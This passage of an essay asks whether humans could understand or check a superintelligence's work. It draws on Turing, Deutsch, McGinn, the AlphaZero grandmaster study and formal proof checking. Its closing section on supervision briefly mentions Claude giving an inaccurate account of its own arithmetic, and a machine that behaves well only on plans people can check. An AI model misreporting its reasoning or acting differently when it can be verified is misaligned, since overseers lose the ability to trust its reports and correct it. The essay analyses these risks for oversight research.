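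"Diminishing returns" can also describe very different outcomes. If a collective becomes a billion times larger and its output grows with the square root of its size, it produces about 32,000 times as much. If each tenfold increase in size instead adds an amount equal to the collective's original output, it produces only ten times as much. Returns diminish in both cases, but only the second supports the view that superintelligence would be a modest improvement. Nobody has measured which curve large AI collectives would follow, and it probably differs between fields.

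The sceptics therefore have a stronger case about how quickly AI could progress than about how far it could go. They are also right that extra intelligence helps little with some tasks. AI Impacts gives the examples of choosing lunch from a menu and writing down a phone number. People already do these nearly as well as possible, although a machine might do them faster or more cheaply. But a mind can sometimes get around a task's limits. Yudkowsky points out that a superintelligence determined to win a real game of noughts and crosses might sabotage its opponent.

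## Whether a better mind could understand what humans cannot

A superintelligence might solve a problem no human has solved and then explain the solution so that people understand it. Or people might be unable to understand the solution, however long the machine spent explaining it. Universality is the thesis that a human with enough time and memory can compute, or can understand, whatever any other mind can. Cognitive closure is the thesis that there are some truths a given type of mind can never grasp. Universality is much easier to defend for computing than for understanding.

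### What a person with a pencil can compute

When Alan Turing described his idealised computing machine in 1936, "computers" were people who did calculations by rote for businesses and governments. Turing wanted to capture exactly what such a person could do by following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for a method to count as mechanical. The method must have a finite number of exact instructions, produce the result in a finite number of steps, be something a person can carry out with only paper and pencil, and require no insight.

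Turing's thesis is that his machines can carry out every method of this kind. The converse is easier to establish, because a machine's program is itself a list of exact instructions that a person can work through. This gives an argument about superintelligence:

1. A superintelligence on a digital computer is a program.
2. A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time can carry out the steps of any program.
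3. So a person could produce any answer that the superintelligence produces.
4. So the superintelligence is better only in having more speed and memory.

The first three steps are secure for digital machines. Extending the argument to every possible mind requires the further premise that some program can imitate anything a physical object does, to any desired level of detail. An essay published by the Oxford Martin School states this as a law of physics. Turing did not prove it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that versions of his thesis about physics or the mind are at best distantly related to the original.

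The fourth step is the weak one, because a person can produce an answer without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this in 1980 by imagining himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write fluent answers without understanding a word. Some critics reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese, but even if they are right, the man does not. Someone who worked out a superintelligence's plan by hand could likewise have the complete plan without understanding why it should work.

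Turing's conditions allow for this, since the last one is that the work takes no insight. Following rules can still lead to understanding. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli published rules for calculating with the square roots of negative numbers, which helped him solve equations although nobody could say what such numbers were. Mathematicians did not interpret them as points on a plane until around 1800, and they had to think of that interpretation themselves because the rules did not supply it.

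### Humans as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, makes the stronger claim that humans could understand anything. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that all thinking is computation, so human brains can think whatever an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, which technology could extend. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that all thinkers create explanations in the same way, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He calls humans "universal explainers", meaning that they could reach any explanation another mind could.

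Deutsch distinguishes understanding from following rules. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview with the Dutch research organisation TNO, he says that people play chess by trying to understand the position, not by checking every option. He thinks the ability to explain has no upper limit, much as ten digits with place values can express any whole number, while Roman numerals run out of symbols. In both cases, a small change in the rules could make a limited system unlimited.

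The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees with David Deutsch. He suggests that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's, according to Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch replies by imagining aliens with a special brain part for a concept that humans lack. He argues that this part can only be a kind of computer, which exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could compute the same signals, so a person with the device attached could have the concept too.

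This reply largely concedes what Rees suggested, because people who need a new brain part to grasp a concept could not grasp it before. Deutsch also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody rewired its neurons in enough detail. If so, the ape already has adequate hardware for quantum theory and lacks only the right program. Humans might lack a program in the same way, and no fact about their hardware could rule that out.

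Patel also asked about the more than 20% of American adults who scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey. People at that level may be unable to add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that, unless they have brain damage, these people lack the relevant culture and interests, not the hardware. He compared them to a friend who will never learn Mandarin because the friend doesn't want to enough. Patel found it strange that people would choose to fail at exactly the tasks that lower ability would make them fail.

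Deutsch similarly attributes the hundreds of thousands of years of prehistory with almost no innovation to cultures that suppressed new ideas, not to inadequate brains. He may be right, but anyone can blame a failure to understand on missing knowledge or motivation, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim that humans are universal explainers.

### The case for cognitive closure

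In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if that mind cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Dogs cannot grasp what an electron is but people can, so a property can be beyond one type of mind without being magical.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can at least begin to solve, from mysteries, which may be permanently beyond them. *Cognitive Capacity*, a blog post, describes his example of rats, which can learn very complicated mazes but not one in which the correct path turns right at every prime-numbered branch. Chomsky considers it a truism that humans have limits too, because their brains are biological organs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion in 1983. He expected that any structure that makes some thoughts possible for a mind would exclude others.

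The biological argument makes some limit likely but does not locate it. McGinn tried to do so for consciousness:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience.
2. Introspection reveals experiences but not the brain.
3. Perception, even with the help of scanners, reveals the brain but not experiences.
4. People have no other way to form a concept of the property that links the two.
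5. So people cannot grasp it, even though it exists.

The fourth step needs much more support, since scientists form many concepts of things that nobody can perceive. McGinn answers that these concepts still extend what people do perceive, as when they think of molecules as tiny objects. This answer works for molecules but is much less convincing for a quantum state, which resembles nothing in experience and which physicists describe with mathematics.

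A long failure to understand something is also poor evidence that humans cannot understand it. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn what stars are made of. About 25 years later, chemists and physicists were identifying elements in the Sun from its light.

### Whether writing and mathematics extend human reach

Rats cannot write down the turns of a maze and look for a pattern. A person who walked a maze without noticing that its turns followed the prime numbers could list the turns, ask a mathematician or test thousands of possible rules by computer. Anyone who believes in cognitive closure has to explain why people using such methods would not eventually reach every truth.

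One view is that tools such as notebooks and notation extend memory but not the ability to form concepts, since a notebook helps only someone who has an idea of what to write in it. Bombelli's numbers are a counterexample, because the notation came before the concept.

Critics of McGinn also point out that failing to "grasp" a theory can mean two things. A mind might be unable to represent the theory at all, as a rat cannot represent prime numbers, or it might represent the theory correctly but be unable to picture it or find it intuitive. Nobody can picture ten dimensions, but anyone who knows Pythagoras's theorem can calculate a distance in them by adding ten squares instead of two and taking the square root. Humans may be able to represent much of what seems closed to them, even if they cannot imagine it.

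Experiments on language also suggest that a limit on one mental faculty is not always a limit on the whole mind. In The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, Chomsky and the neuroscientist Andrea Moro discuss Moro's work on languages that are "impossible" for the human brain. In one study from 2003, volunteers learned invented rules that no real language uses, such as always placing the word for "not" at a fixed position in the sentence. They managed to apply these rules, but a brain area that became more active as they learned real grammar did not respond in the same way, apparently because they solved the task as a puzzle.

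None of this proves that people can understand everything. As a commenter says in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, if there is something that humans cannot think of, then they cannot think of it. People can list concepts that rats lack only because people have those concepts. A superintelligence might provide evidence that some ideas are beyond humans by repeatedly producing results that work but that nobody can learn to understand. Even then, people would have to decide whether they were unable to understand the idea or the machine had explained it badly.

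### When a difference of degree becomes a difference in kind

Universality assumes unlimited time. At one operation a second, without sleep, a calculation of 10¹² operations takes

10¹² / (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 32,000 years.

At one step per second, a person could finish about one four-hundredth of a trillion-step calculation in an 80-year life, which contains about 2.5 billion seconds. A processor that performs two billion operations a second could finish the whole calculation in about eight minutes. Calculations of this length are ordinary. For example, checking a logical formula with 40 true-or-false variables case by case takes 2⁴⁰ steps, slightly more than 10¹². A language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations for each short piece of text it writes, so computing a single word by hand could take a person more than 6,000 years.

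Within a human lifetime, a difference in speed therefore amounts to a difference in kind. Goldfeder and colleagues used the same point when they disputed with Hassabis whether humans are general. Another commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* applies it to ideas, arguing that finite memory limits which theories a person can entertain at all.

Deutsch replies that people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. At present, though, a computer speeds up the calculation and gives the person the result. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom distinguishes a mind's "direct reach" from its "indirect reach", which includes whatever it could do by first creating another kind of mind. People may have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, because they might build one. But the machine would then understand things that its builders might not. To understand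 them too, people would have to enlarge their memory and speed up their thinking, and nobody knows how to do that.

The number of steps matters less when there is a shortcut. Adding up all the whole numbers from 1 to 10¹² one by one would also take about 32,000 years. Someone who notices that the first and last numbers have the same sum as the second and second-last, and so on, can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to get the answer in a minute and know why it is correct. So whether people could understand a superintelligence's work depends less on how long the machine took than on whether the result has a short explanation.

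Some results may have no short explanation. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to settle a question about colouring whole numbers red or blue. They asked whether it can be done so that no three numbers for which a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, which would take about 250,000 years to read at 25 characters a second. Each step is simple, and nothing in the proof is closed to humans in McGinn's sense, but nobody has found a short reason why the colouring fails at 7,825.

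### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Chess offers a test of whether people can learn concepts from a machine that plays much better than they do. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts inside AlphaZero that human games lacked, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

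When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares many possible sequences of moves. The researchers took its preferred sequence and some worse ones, and searched for a pattern in its internal numbers that was consistently stronger, or consistently weaker, along the preferred sequence. Each such pattern was a candidate concept. They then applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it improved on new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
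- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of what remained.

Less than 2% of the candidate concepts were kept. Each grandmaster first attempted puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

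| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to give up its queen later. People can follow this idea once they see it, but it runs against the principles they normally use to choose moves.

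The study mildly supports universality. It had four participants and no comparison group that practised on other puzzles. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves, although Schut and colleagues think that players of this strength do so anyway. The filters also kept only concepts that a learner could pick up from examples, so the study could not have discovered an unteachable one. The 97.6% is not the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that people cannot learn, because some of the discarded candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

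The grandmasters also learned the concepts without an explanation in words. The researchers describe the concepts but admit that their descriptions may be incomplete. If the people who found a concept cannot put it into words, the grandmasters' better scores may reflect trained instinct more than an understanding they could pass on.

A different chess program gives some reason for caution. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the program's early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones, which contribute most to its strength. The program may replace human concepts with others as it works towards a move, or it may keep them in a form that is harder to detect.

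### Checking a proof without following it

In mathematics, people can sometimes be sure that a machine's proof is correct without understanding the proof. They can write the theorem and proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. Checking is a mechanical method in Turing's sense, so it takes no insight. People still have to understand the definitions and the statement of the theorem, but these may take ten lines even if the proof takes ten thousand.

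Without a formal proof, experts have to read the argument, and checking a plausible one can take them much longer than a machine takes to write it. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research questions that they had answered but whose answers they had kept secret. OpenAI first judged that six of its model's answers were probably correct, then accepted that one of the six was wrong after outside specialists had examined them.

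When a computer can check a proof, people still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to solve. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of questions. The checker correctly accepted the proof, but mathematicians noticed that the formal statement was an easier version of the problem than the one people cared about most.

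In January 2026 Aristotle turned an argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 into a formal proof for another Erdős problem, number 728. Somebody then used the formal proof to write an explanation for human readers, so people knew the proof was correct before they understood it. The hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released later in 2026 are a harder test of whether people can keep up, because machines can now write proofs faster than mathematicians can digest them. A backlog of unread proofs would be evidence of too few readers rather than of cognitive closure.

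### What this means for supervising a superintelligence

Suppose a superintelligence proposes to end a crop disease by releasing a modified fungus. Its supervisors might be able to understand the plan, check it without understanding it, or do neither.

| If this is true | What supervisors could do |
|---|---|
| Humans are universal explainers and have enough time | learn why the fungus works and look for flaws in the reasoning |
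| Humans are universal only in principle | follow a summary, examine some parts closely and test the rest |
| The plan depends on concepts closed to humans | test the results that they can describe and measure |

Even if human understanding is universal, it may come too late to be useful. An explanation that takes a biologist forty years to follow is no use to a farmer who must decide this season. The machine could summarize it, but someone would then have to trust that the summary left out nothing important. An explanation can also be clear but false. Claude, for example, said it had carried the 1 in a sum that it had worked out another way. Being able to understand each of an AGI's ideas afterwards also would not let people predict them. Deutsch himself holds that, short of running an AGI, nobody can prove what it will never think.

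But closure would not make supervision hopeless. People used willow bark against pain for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry. Supervisors could grow infected crops in a sealed greenhouse, release the fungus and see whether the disease disappears and other plants survive. They would only need to understand what counts as success and harm to run this test.

But most plans lack anything like a proof checker. Nobody can write "does no serious damage" in Lean, and a definition that leaves something out would fail as the statement of problem 124 did. A greenhouse trial also cannot reveal damage that appears only after twenty years in the wild. If supervisors cannot follow the reasoning either, they can neither understand nor check the most important part of the plan.

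People who could not check a machine's plan could refuse it and go without its benefits, or rely on the machine's record. A long run of successes would be good evidence if the machine treated all plans alike, but much weaker evidence if it could tell which plans people were able to check.
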